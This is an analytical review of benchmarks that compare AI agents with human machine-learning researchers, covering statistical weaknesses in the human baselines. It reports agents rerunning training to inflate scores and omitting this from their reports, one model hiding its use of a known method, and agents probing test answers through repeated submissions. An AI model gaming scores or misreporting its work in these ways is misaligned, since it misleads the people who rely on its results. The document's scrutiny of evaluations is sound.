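The most obvious imbalance favours the experts, because the comparison sets the model's average run against the best of about three human attempts. A score of 1.14 against their 1.00 therefore understates the model's lead. The compute multiplier is even stricter toward models that finish behind, because at each score it uses the expert who reached it in the least chip time, so it can combine one expert's fast start with another's strong finish.

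The small number of experts is a more serious problem, because the intervals don't account for it. To calculate them, Jaffe and Sherburn randomly resampled the tasks and the model runs 1,000 times and measured how much the results varied, but they kept the human results fixed. The intervals therefore cover variation in the tasks and in the models' runs, but not the chance that three other experts would have done better or worse. This could matter a good deal, because the paper reports a large variance in human performance.

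On the final score, the lower end of Opus 5.5's interval is 1.01, and almost any allowance for luck in which experts were recruited would push it below 1. Opus 5.5 also had the highest score of 20 models, and the highest of many noisy scores usually overstates performance a little. I think its lead over the best expert is likely but not established. Its lead over a typical expert from this group is much better supported, since a typical attempt scored below 1.

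The refused task could also change the result. Jaffe and Sherburn treat a refusal as missing data, which is reasonable in a test of ability. If they had scored it as a complete failure, which counts as 0.01 in their formula, Opus 5.5's overall score would have dropped from 1.14 to 0.63. If Opus 5.5 had attempted the task, it would have needed a score of at least 0.40 on it to stay above 1 overall, because the overall score is a geometric mean. That seems probable for a model that averaged 1.14 on the other tasks, though the experts had to do a task that Opus 5.5 refused.

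The winner depended on the time limit in METR's and OpenAI's earlier trials, but the limit seems to matter little here. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut off every attempt at various points from 10 hours onward, Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4. They also saw no clear evidence that the experts would have overtaken the models with more chip time. The slow human start seen in other trials may be partly hidden here, because the experts had done their reading beforehand and the budget counts only the hours when the chip is busy.

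The model also had a much smaller budget, about a thirtieth of what an expert's attempt cost. On the four tasks that Jaffe and Sherburn plotted by cost, Opus 5.5 consistently did better than the experts for less money. Unlike in METR's NanoGPT study, there was no spending level at which the experts became better value. Better use of the model might also raise its score. On six tasks, making Opus 5.0 produce more reasoning between experiments raised its compute multiplier by an estimated 38% and its cost by 53%, though the interval for the gain includes zero. In those runs, the model commonly wrote down a numerical prediction before an experiment and listed the conditions under which it would stop the experiment.

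#### The Coder and the monitors

Anthropic made both the winning model, Opus 5.5, and the Coder. Opus 5.5 might describe experiments in a way that suits another Claude model, which would give it an advantage over the experts and other companies' models. There is little sign of this in the results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a final score of 1.13, almost identical to Opus 5.5's, and about the same share of its experiments were rejected (2.4% against 2.2%).

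People had more trouble with the arrangement. The monitor rejected about 12% of experiments in the best human attempts. Three-quarters of all rejections of human proposals were for missing necessary details. The rejections themselves probably did little to hold the experts back, because rejected experiments used no chip time, no expert reached the 120-hour limit, and the experts' rejection rate fell by 69% between their first and last ten hours of chip time.

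A bigger concern is that a researcher who normally reads her own code and logs may miss things when she sees only a report. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this on a model. They let Opus 4.8 do the whole job alone, writing and running its own code, and its compute multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the Coder. The ratio between the two is 1.05, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.67, so the test found no clear effect in either direction. (Working alone did cut the cost of a run from $190 to $101.)

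They don't report the same test with people. The experts asked the Liaison a median of 28 questions per attempt. About a third of the model runs asked none, and the rest asked a median of four. This could mean people missed having a direct view of the work more than the models did. If so, the arrangement favoured the models, and letting experts work directly with the code might have raised the human baseline.

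Reward hacking is another possible source of error. An auditor based on Opus 5.5 checked every run for scores obtained in ways the task didn't permit, such as training on the validation data. It flagged none of the official solutions from Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0 at its highest setting. Jaffe and Sherburn confirmed flagged cases by hand, but that doesn't catch violations the auditor missed. Because the auditor was built on the winning model, it may be too lenient toward doubtful shortcuts that model takes.

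Because of the ban on AI advice, this trial does not test an expert who can consult Opus 5.5. Such an expert might well beat both the model and the people in the trial.

These checks support a narrower version of the claim. On seven machine learning problems with a clear score and a budget of 40 chip hours, Opus 5.5 did better on average than a typical expert who had no AI help with the thinking, and probably better than the best of about three such experts.

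### Optimising a metric, or research taste?

A common worry is that tests like this measure skill at optimising a metric, which isn't what most researchers mean by taste. Every TasteVal task comes with a fast, reliable score, so a Researcher can get a long way by trying sensible changes and keeping those that raise it. Much of the difficulty in real research comes earlier, in finding a question worth asking and a way to tell whether the answer is good.

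This objection is about whether doing better on TasteVal means doing better research. It doesn't affect the comparison between the model and the experts, since the experts could see the same scores.

Jaffe and Sherburn claim to measure only the experimental side of taste, and they list easy verification among the reasons their result may overstate what models can do. Scoring typically takes less than ten minutes, and the tasks run on one chip, far less than leading laboratories use. Jaffe and Sherburn also rated the tasks on METR's list of 16 features that make real work messy. The average was 7.5, compared with about 3.7 for METR's original time-horizon tasks. But they assigned the 7.5 themselves, and they say the features their tasks lack are among the most important for frontier research.

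Their most useful response was an experiment that hid the metric. For four of the tasks, they removed the validation data, the scores and the scoring program, and told the Researcher that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier on those tasks fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Four tasks are too few for either drop to be statistically significant, but both multipliers fell by more than half, which is hard to dismiss.

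Both models responded by building their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that matched its guess about what the hidden test contained. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and its scores on that data were often a poor guide to its scores on the hidden test. Deciding how to measure progress is surely part of research taste, and Opus 5.0 did it more sensibly here.

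The experts never attempted the hidden-metric version. The figure of 0.54 compares a model that couldn't see its score with experts who could, so it understates how the model would do against experts who couldn't see theirs. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't run Opus 5.5 on this version. If its multiplier fell by the same proportion as Opus 5.0's, it would drop from 2.30 to about 1.1, roughly level with experts who could see their scores. That is a guess based on four tasks and a different model, but it suggests that the result doesn't come only from chasing a visible score. It is unknown whether Opus 5.5 would still beat the experts if neither could see a score.

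#### Novelty and prediction

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model, Claude Fable 5.0, search the literature and sort 540 official solutions from 18 models into four classes by originality. A "tuned" solution follows an existing recipe, a "composed" one combines published parts, a "modified" one changes the structure of at least one part, and an "invented" one contains a part that isn't in the literature.

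None of the 540 was invented, and neither were any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. Better runs tended to have more composed and modified solutions. The experts' solutions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, so the experts didn't invent anything either. This makes it hard to use TasteVal to judge whether people or models are more original. The tasks may reward good combinations of known methods, or 40 hours on one chip may be too little for a new idea to improve results. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute the models' progress so far to shallow and moderate optimisation, and warn that it may slow if further gains require new ideas.

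Another of their tests comes closer to measuring whether models understand what they are doing. They gave models the description of an experiment from one of the main runs, along with that run's earlier experiments and scores, and asked them to predict the new experiment's score. They measured the error in units of the typical change between one score and the next. Predicting the last score again gives an average error of 0.61, and random variation in training makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models' average error is about halfway between those two numbers.

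The result counts against the strongest form of the objection, because a model that only tried things and kept what worked would not need this ability. It does not show whether models predict better than experts, because Jaffe and Sherburn give no human predictions to compare with.

None of these tests involves choosing the problem. Anthropic's similarly named TASTE benchmark comes closer, since it compares which research proposals models prefer with which ones experienced researchers prefer.

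## Published results as the human bar

Many evaluators avoid the cost of recruiting people by comparing the agent's score with the best score that human researchers have published for the task. Researchers often call this score the state of the art. In three tests from 2026, agents beat it on 4 of 20 tasks, 1 of 5 and 3 of 6.

### What goes into a published result

A paper reports a final score but rarely how long the work took. It may have taken one student a month or a team a year. An evaluator who gives an agent 24 hours therefore doesn't know how much more time the humans had, though they almost certainly had more.

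Published results also leave out failed attempts. The method in a paper is usually one of several that its authors tried, and other groups may have worked on the same problem and published nothing. If 20 equally good groups each make one attempt and the best result becomes the record, another equally good group would have only about a 5% chance of beating it in one attempt. So an agent that falls short of a published record may still be as good as a typical researcher in the field. The same is true of the winning contest entries that Zhang and colleagues used as their bar.

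Other conditions favour the agent. As with old Kaggle contests, the solution may be in the model's training data, and the agent can use methods that didn't exist when people set the record. The evaluator also tells the agent which problem to work on and how to measure success, which the original researchers may have spent months deciding.

Records also differ in how much work went into them. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test on the record for training a small image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible on one chip. This record was chosen partly because people had put some effort into improving it, but not a great deal. Beating such a record does improve on human work, but is much weaker evidence than beating one that hundreds of researchers compete over.

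### Four tasks out of twenty

In February 2026, a team from Meta and two British universities released *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri et al.), a set of 20 tasks taken from 17 machine learning papers. They reported that agents exceeded the best published result on four tasks and failed to match it on the other sixteen.

Each task consists of a problem, a dataset and a measure of success. In one, the agent predicts how similar two sentences are, and the score is the correlation between its ranking and the correct one. The agent gets no starting code and has more than 12 hours to write a program that trains a model. It can use the internet and download pretrained models. The evaluators then score the predictions.

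Lupidi and colleagues took the human scores from online leaderboards, limited to records set between 2020 and 2025. They confirmed each number in the original paper, made sure the data and measure were the same, and replaced the record if they found a better one. Without this last step, an agent can "beat the state of the art" simply because the leaderboard is out of date. They built about 100 tasks this way and kept the 20 that were most practical and accurate, so the set isn't a random sample of machine learning problems.

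The result probably understates what agents could do even in February 2026, because none of the models tested was among the strongest available. They were OpenAI's GPT-4o, o3-mini and two gpt-oss models, Meta's CWM and Mistral's Devstral. But contamination may have helped them. A record from 2020 is old enough to be in the training data of any of these models, although Lupidi and colleagues describe the benchmark as uncontaminated.

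The count of four also pools all the agents, so any single agent may not have passed all four records. The count supports the claim that agents have passed published results on some tasks, but a laboratory can't learn from it how often its chosen agent would do so.

### One run out of fifteen

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, took more care over contamination and reported how often the agent succeeded. They started with 1,387 papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025, most of them probably too recent for the models to have seen. They chose five and deleted each paper's new method from its code, leaving the data, the scoring program and the older methods. The agent's task was to beat the older methods and, if possible, the deleted one.

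The evaluators also put each deleted method back and ran it to check that it came close to the score in the paper. Published numbers can be hard to reproduce, and if the original method couldn't reach the published score on the evaluators' machine, an agent's failure to reach it would be weak evidence against the agent.

An agent based on GPT-5 made three attempts at each of the five tasks. It had one GPU, 12 to 24 hours, and about $10 to $20 for model use. Only one of the 15 attempts, on a task about explaining predictions from time series, beat the older methods. It beat them by 11.5% and also beat the deleted method. The five tasks were divided into 39 smaller ones, and on average the agent completed only 26.5% of these.

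The agent's $20 budget was tiny compared with the cost of writing a conference paper, which put it at a disadvantage. More time alone would probably not have helped much, since its progress levelled off after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues attribute the failures to several problems, including poor time management, overconfidence in weak ideas and trouble running experiments in parallel. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 also succeeded occasionally but failed often.

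#### Best runs and average runs

The agent beat the published method in one of the 15 runs, a success rate of 7%. The rate rises to 20% if only the best of the three runs on each task counts, because the agent then succeeded on one task in five. That success was on the time-series task, where one success in three attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

An agent's best score can be far above its average, because a research attempt that goes wrong may score close to zero. In an invented example, the published method scores 78, and an agent's three runs score 80, 8 and 5. The agent's best run beats the published method, but its average is 31.

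Garikaparthi and colleagues report both the average and the best of three, but they divide the agent's score by the published score without first subtracting the starting score. If an older method scores 76 and the published one 80, an agent that just reruns the older method gets 76 / 80 = 0.95, whereas it would get 0 on a scale that starts at the older method's score. An average just below 1 on this benchmark could therefore mean that the agent made no improvement on older methods.

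For GPT-5 on this small budget, "reached a published result once" holds and "does so reliably" fails.

### Ten configurations out of seventy-two

Newer models did somewhat better in August 2026. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Designs AI*, tested six agents on six tasks for which people had set a record between 2022 and 2026:

- Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek 4 Pro or GLM 5.2
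- OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5
- Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini Flash 3.5
- MLEvolve, also with GPT-5.5.

Each agent worked on each task both with and without a collection of human papers and code for the task, for a total of 72 configurations. In each, the agent had up to 24 hours on one V100, an older type of GPU, and could submit up to ten solutions. It saw a score after every submission, and Yang and colleagues kept the best score.

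Ten of the 72 configurations reached or passed the published best, but eight of those were on a single task, recognising emotions in short texts. On the other five tasks, two of 60 did. Claude Opus 4.8 beat the record for identifying bird species from photographs, and GLM 5.2 beat the one for forecasting weather data. No agent passed more than two of the six records under either condition.

The gap between the agents and the published record also varied a lot. In classifying papers in a citation network, the best agent scored 0.771, against the published 0.780. On one forecasting task, the best agent's error was 35% higher than the record.

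Keeping the best of ten scores on the same test data favours the agents, which matters most when the margin is small. The eight wins on emotions were by 0.003 to 0.012 on a scale that ends at 1, so some of the narrowest could be luck. The published figure may be lucky too, and it's hard to say how far the two effects cancel out.

#### How many successes should we expect?

Ten wins out of 72 is a better result than it sounds, because the agents were up against the best of many human attempts. Yang and colleagues collected between 24 and 81 published human results per task, which allows a rough calculation of how often an agent would win if its solutions were exactly as good as the published ones.

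Suppose all agent solutions and human results come from the same distribution. An agent with ten solutions against 24 human results then has the highest of the 34 scores with probability 10/34, or 29%. With 12 configurations, that would mean about 3.5 successes per task.

| Task | Human results | Chance of beating all of them | Expected successes out of 12 | Actual successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
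| Bird species | 44 | 19% | 2.2 | 1 |
| Emotions in text | 24 | 29% | 3.5 | 8 |
| Citation network | 81 | 11% | 1.3 | 0 |
| Link prediction | 27 | 27% | 3.2 | 0 |
| Forecasting (ETTh1) | 76 | 12% | 1.4 | 0 |
| Forecasting (Weather) | 75 | 12% | 1.4 | 1 |

In total, about 13 successes would be expected, and there were 10. Thirteen is probably too high, because an agent's ten solutions are often small variations on the same idea. Yang and colleagues found a median of 3.5 distinct designs per configuration. With 3.5 attempts instead of ten, the expected number falls to about five.

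The overall success rate is roughly what we'd expect if the agents' solutions were about as good as a typical published method. That is a much better result than "failed in 62 cases out of 72" sounds. It doesn't show that the agents match today's researchers, because the human results include older methods and the agents could learn from all of those results. The agents also did far better than the calculation predicts on emotions and worse on link prediction, where the best of them scored 15% below the record.

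The figures support the claim that several agents available in 2026 can beat a published result on some tasks, and most of them did so on one of the six tasks. The figures don't show that agents match the state of the art in general.

### Had the agents read the methods?

When an agent beats a record, it may have found a new method or recalled an old one. To examine this, Yang and colleagues broke each method into parts, such as its starting model and the way it combines predictions, and counted the parts in which an agent's method differed from the closest human one. If two methods differ only in how they combine predictions, the distance between them is 1.

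About 45% of the agents' solutions had the same design as an existing human method, and another 28% differed in one part. Only 3.2% didn't fit the human designs at all, and none of those ranked in the top quarter of solutions for its task.

The agents seem to have relied mostly on what they had learned in training. Five of the six could search the internet, but they looked for existing methods in only 2 of their 60 configurations. When Yang and colleagues supplied papers and code, the agents opened 5.4% of them. Having these references improved the score in 20 of 36 comparisons and lowered it in 15. The lack of a clear benefit could mean that the agents had already learned the methods in training, or that they didn't read the material.

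MLEvolve departed furthest from the human designs and had the worst average rank. With a different model, this scaffold had won medals in 65% of old Kaggle competitions, but here it beat the published best in only one of 12 configurations. Reaching the top tenth of a Kaggle leaderboard is evidently much easier than setting a research record. MLEvolve was also the only agent without internet access, but this probably doesn't explain the difference, because the others used theirs so little.

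Yang and colleagues' data can't show that agents recombine old ideas while people invent new ones. They built their catalogue of designs from the human methods, so every human method fits into it by definition. A fair comparison would remove one human paper at a time and check whether its method fits into a catalogue built from the rest. Many published methods might turn out to be recombinations too. When Jaffe and Sherburn classified the solutions in TasteVal by originality, they found no inventions by the human experts either.

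All ten successful configurations used an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models. Ensembles usually raise scores, but researchers who want to show that a new method works often report its results without an ensemble. If the published records came from single models, part of the agents' advantage comes from ensembling, which the researchers could also have done.

### Rediscovering a hidden method

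A more direct test of research ability is to hide a recent human discovery from an agent and see whether it can find something as good. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes early results from one such test, InnovationEval. Owen and Bye work with Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

The hidden method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a way for a language model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. It is used in post-training, when developers improve a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Two agents, based on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had to develop a new post-training method that beat a strong existing one. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each could use 3,000 GPU-hours, 125 times as many as each configuration had in Yang and colleagues' study.

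Neither agent came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower, so this comparison gave it more time than SDPO. The figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared the two after similar training times and counted only the part of the gain that the task allowed. Even that gain seems to have come from earlier methods that the model could copy. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

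#### The gains that Epoch threw out

Both agents had reported better results than these, but Owen and Bye excluded the gains that came from repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best scores. The agents did these reruns when they struggled to make progress. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", a checkpoint being a copy of a model saved during training. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its final report, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention them in its report.

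METR found on the NanoGPT speedrun that chance variation between training runs can make a useless method look good. In an invented example, SDPO improves the score by 10 points. An agent's method improves nothing, but its scores are normally distributed across runs, with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Runs of the useless method | Average gain of the best run | Apparent share of the human gain |
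|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 points | 0% |
| 2 | 1.1 points | 11% |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 23% |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 31% |
| 20 | 3.7 points | 37% |

After 20 runs, the agent could report more than a third of the human improvement without having improved anything.

Running one method ten times and keeping the best score shows only which run was luckiest. The best run might produce a slightly better model, but it's no evidence of a better method, and the agents' task was to find a method. Trying ten different methods and keeping the best is ordinary research, because the best one may really be better than the others. The remedy, as in METR's study, is to run the chosen method again and report the new score.

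In the transcripts, both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking but say it's unclear whether the models were deliberately cheating or confused. Either way, a person has to check the results before relying on them, which takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. Evaluators who relied on the agents' own reports would have overestimated both models.

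#### Knowing the answer

Owen and Bye also tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its report, although it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several experiments with negative results. Neither model matched the paper's result, and neither did models that were given the paper.

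Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks. This is plausible, but a published score can also depend on details that the paper leaves out. Running the original code in the agents' environment, as Garikaparthi and colleagues did for their five tasks, is the way to tell these explanations apart.

The newer models' results raise a different worry about contamination. If nobody had read GPT-6 Astra's transcript, its score would have looked like evidence of research ability. When an evaluator reuses the same hidden paper with each new generation of models, scores will rise partly because more of the models were trained on it.

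InnovationEval is evidence against the claim that agents can do the research that produced SDPO. But the result covers only one discovery, chosen because it had worked. We don't know how many human teams would have found something as good from the same starting point with 3,000 GPU-hours. If most would have failed, the test shows that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are worse than the successful team, but not that they are worse than most teams.

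Claude Opus 5.5 did better than recruited experts on TasteVal, but this is compatible with the InnovationEval result. The TasteVal experts had about a week each and combined or adjusted known methods, whereas the SDPO team had produced a new one. Opus 5.5 is also a different model from the two that attempted InnovationEval without knowing the answer. Stronger models have since appeared, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) puts both models at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

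### From one success to reliable success

The best evidence that agents can regularly beat published results comes from *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of 48 computer science tasks. Like ResearchGym, it removes a paper's contribution from its code, and the agent has to beat the original result. The best of 12 agents, Claude Opus 5.5, did so in 58% of its runs.

That figure counts each run separately, so one lucky run can't make a whole task count as a success. The agent sees its scores on one set of tests while it works, but its final score comes from another set it never sees. Keeping the luckiest result on the visible tests therefore helps much less than it did in Yang and colleagues' study.

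But we can't tell from the 58% how reliable the agent is on a given task. It could pass 28 of the 48 tasks every time and never pass the other 20, or it could have roughly the same chance on each. In the first case, a laboratory could rely on the agent for the kinds of tasks it always passes. In the second, the laboratory would need to check every result.

The tasks also cover 13 fields, including databases, security and robotics, so success on them isn't necessarily success at inventing machine learning methods. The gap between 58% here and 7% in ResearchGym may come from the tasks, the models or both. Contamination could contribute too, since the original papers' code had been released. Still, the best agent beat the published code more often than not on these 48 problems.

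Radar Digital's *FrontierML* describes a November 2026 benchmark of 25 research challenges from the startup Synthetic Sciences. Agents get 12 hours with H100 chips and have to develop their own measures of progress. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best average score, 0.523, and no model reached the "high-performance level" on any challenge. Radar Digital doesn't report whether that level comes from human work, so the benchmark can't settle whether agents match machine learning researchers, and a score of 0.523 can't be read as about half of what those researchers achieve.

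An agent that beat every published record still wouldn't have shown that it could do the research behind them. The agent usually gets the problem and a score to improve, as in TasteVal. If the evaluators have deleted a successful method from the code, an improvement certainly exists, but the original researchers couldn't have known that one did. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents got only the main questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors rejected both results.

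## AI laboratories' own comparisons with their staff and applicants

Published records show what people achieved, but not how long they worked or what help they had. AI companies can find this out about their own researchers and, to some extent, their job applicants, so they could make much better comparisons. Anthropic and OpenAI have both compared their models with these people. Outsiders have to rely on what the companies publish about the people in the comparisons, which in one case is a single number.

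### A 52-fold speed-up

Anthropic gives every model it releases the same test, in which the model must make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled researcher "would need four to eight hours to reach 4x", and concludes that Claude became superhuman at this part of research in under a year.

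Claude made the program 52 times as fast and the person made it 4 times as fast, so Claude's version runs 13 times as fast as the person's. This doesn't mean that Claude is 13 times as good at the work, because the ratio depends on what we measure. If the original program takes 104 minutes, the person's version takes 26 and Claude's takes 2, so Claude saved 102 minutes to the person's 78, or 1.3 times as much. If we instead count how many times each of them halved the running time, the person did it twice and Claude 5.7 times, a ratio of 2.9.

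The human figure also reflects early progress rather than the most a person could achieve. METR's and OpenAI's trials showed that people spend much of their first few hours learning the code. A person who kept quadrupling the speed every four to eight hours would reach a 52-fold speedup after 11 to 23 hours. Progress would probably slow before then, but Anthropic gives no human result beyond eight hours, so we can't tell when.

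In a footnote, Anthropic warns against reading much into the absolute multiple, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. It recommends comparing models with each other and with the skilled human instead. The comparison between models is sound, since they all had the same task. The comparison with people is harder to assess, because Anthropic doesn't say whether the human figure was estimated or measured. "Would need" suggests an estimate, but Anthropic calls the comparison like-for-like, which suggests that someone did the task. Anthropic also doesn't say how many people were involved, whether they had AI help, or how long Claude worked. The comparison favours Claude if it had several days or many attempts.

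Mythos Preview probably beats what a skilled person can do on this task in one working day, which is a narrower claim than "superhuman". Even if people reached a 12-fold speed-up in a day, Claude's program would be more than four times as fast as theirs. Outsiders could check this only if Anthropic published the starting code, the correctness checks, Claude's working time and number of attempts, and each person's speed-up hour by hour. To support the word "superhuman", Anthropic would also have to give some of those people a week or more.

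### Applicants with two hours

Anthropic knows much more about the people in another comparison, because they were applying for jobs. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic said the model had scored higher than any human candidate on the company's test for performance engineers, who make AI systems run faster. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic ran several attempts and selected the best.

Tristan Hume, who designed the test, later described it in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*. Applicants have to reduce the number of clock cycles a program takes on a simulated chip. About 1,000 people completed the test over a year and a half. The time limit was originally four hours, but Hume later cut it to two. Anthropic usually asks applicants not to use AI on take-home tests, but explicitly allowed it on this one.

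The best applicant within the two-hour limit had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model. Opus 4.5 was therefore compared with a person using an AI assistant, which is a stronger baseline than an unaided person.

| Who | Time | Clock cycles (fewer is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, internal scaffold | Many hours | 2,164 |
| Best applicant | 2 hours | About 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | Casual session | 1,790 |
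| Claude Opus 4.5, internal scaffold | 2 hours | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, internal scaffold | 11.5 hours | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, improved scaffold | Many hours | 1,363 |
| Best person | No limit | Not published, but well ahead of Claude |

After two hours in the internal scaffold, Opus 4.5's solution took about 12% fewer cycles than the best applicant's. But Hume writes that, with unlimited time, the fastest human solution ever submitted is substantially better than anything Claude had achieved, even with a great deal of extra computing. VentureBeat reported that without a time limit Opus 4.5 matched the best candidate ever, though this presumably means the best candidate within the two-hour limit.

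The two-hour limit favours the model, because people typically spend half of that time reading and understanding the problem, according to Hume.Tak­ing the best of several attempts also favours the model, but the human score it had to beat was also the best, from a much larger group. An agent exactly as good as the applicants would need as many attempts as there were applicants to have an even chance of beating them all. Hume doesn't say how many of the 1,000 applicants took the two-hour version.

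Claude reached 1,790 cycles in the Claude Code session only after a hint. It had passed the hiring threshold in under an hour and then stopped, convinced that the chip's memory speed made further improvement impossible. Most applicants reach the same wrong conclusion. Claude found the trick after Hume told it what cycle count was achievable, and the same hint might have kept an applicant looking too. Hume mentions no such hint for the runs in the internal scaffold, so their score of 1,579 cycles is better evidence of how Claude compares with applicants.

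The claim holds for this test with a two-hour limit. Anthropic's own evidence contradicts the broader claim that Opus 4.5 was a better performance engineer than any applicant, because people outperformed the model when given unlimited time. Newer models may have closed that gap.

Hume has since replaced the test. He dropped his first idea for a new one because Opus 4.5 solved it when given longer to think, and he suspects it drew on the experience of the many engineers who had already struggled with similar problems. Applicants now solve puzzles with a tiny, unusual set of instructions, and Opus 4.5 did worse on these than Hume's colleagues. This is weak evidence that people are better in general, because he was looking for problems that Claude couldn't solve.

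Anthropic has released the original test, so anyone can run an agent on it or recruit people to take it. To check the launch claim, outsiders would also need the applicants' scores on the two-hour version and the number of attempts Claude made to get its best result. To check the claim about unlimited time, they would need the best human cycle count and the number of hours it took to reach. Releasing the test makes it less useful for evaluating later models, whose training data may include solutions.

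### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also compared Claude's decisions with those of its own researchers. It found 129 moments in work sessions from early 2026 when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. It rated Opus 4.5's step better than the researcher's 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

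The human baseline in this comparison is low because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's decision had room for improvement. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison isn't like-for-like. It repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

The two results give a rough idea of how Claude would do on all decisions. If Mythos Preview wins 64% of the time after weak human decisions and 20% after strong ones, it wins more than half the time overall only if more than 68% of researchers' decisions are weak. That seems unlikely, though most decisions may fall somewhere between the two groups. The test is more useful for comparing models, which is how Anthropic mainly uses it. A fair comparison with staff would need a random sample of decisions, preferably judged by people who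 don't know which suggestion came from the model. Anthropic would also have to publish how it drew the sample and how often the judges agreed.

### Two researchers and nine agents

In April 2026, Anthropic moved from testing AI on single decisions to testing it on a whole research project. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 work on the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The paper reports that the agents "outperform human researchers".

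The result is a normalised score, where 0 is the accuracy of the weak teacher and 1 is the accuracy of the strong model (the student) when it trains on correct answers. If those accuracies were 60% and 80%, a method that recovered 0.23 of the gap would bring the student to 64.6%, and one that recovered 0.97 would bring it to 79.4%.

| | Two researchers | Nine agents |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Tune four published methods | Find the best method they could |
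| Starting point | Earlier papers | The researchers' own code, plus a suggested direction for each agent |
| Time | 7 days | 800 agent-hours within 5 days |
| Cost | Not reported | About $18,000 |
| Feedback | Not reported | Unlimited scored submissions |
| Best result | 0.23 | 0.97 |

The two researchers were adjusting existing methods to provide a baseline, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The researchers were also authors of the study, and authors usually have less reason than a competitor to keep improving a baseline. Anthropic's summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), describes the agents' work as "five further days" of progress from the human result. A person who took over the researchers' code on day eight would have had the same head start.

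The working time was also unequal. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours in total, about a seventh of the agents' 800. The agents didn't necessarily have a larger budget, because at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in a later study, 112 hours would cost $16,800, close to what the agents cost. The human total leaves out computing costs, which Wen and colleagues don't report.

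The agents could submit entries for scoring without limit. Some trained the same method with many random starting values and kept the luckiest result. Others changed their prediction for one test example and resubmitted to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified cheating entries, but Wen and colleagues acknowledge that repeated scoring made their test set more like a validation set.

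They therefore tried two of the agents' methods on new data. The better one recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline. This is good evidence that the method works beyond the data the agents developed it on. The second method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding.

Anthropic tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its own training system, and found no clear improvement. Anthropic describes this method in its summary as the agents' most effective, but in the full report as one of their top methods, with a score of 0.78. Anthropic may therefore never have tested the method that scored 0.97 in this way.

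The results support the narrower claim that nine agents greatly improved on two researchers' tuning of older methods, on a problem that Anthropic chose partly because it suited automation. They don't show how the agents compare with researchers trying to invent a new method with the same feedback. The code and data are public, so outsiders can rerun the agents' experiments. To check the human baseline, they would need to know the researchers' hours, computing and number of scored trials. A stronger test would give independent researchers the agents' task, starting code and budget.

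### Thirty ideas against 150 attempts

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a larger study, had agents train small models to stop behaving badly in ten ways, such as deceiving or flattering users. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, a different team from the one behind Pro² Agent, also collected ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven.

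| | Researchers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who | 28 people with 30 ideas in total | Five agents per failure, based on Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Time | Up to 8 hours each | Up to 48 hours each |
| Cost of their time | $150 an hour | About $4 an hour |
| Feedback | None | A score after every attempt, plus the other agents' code and results |
| Scored attempts per failure | About 4 | About 150 |

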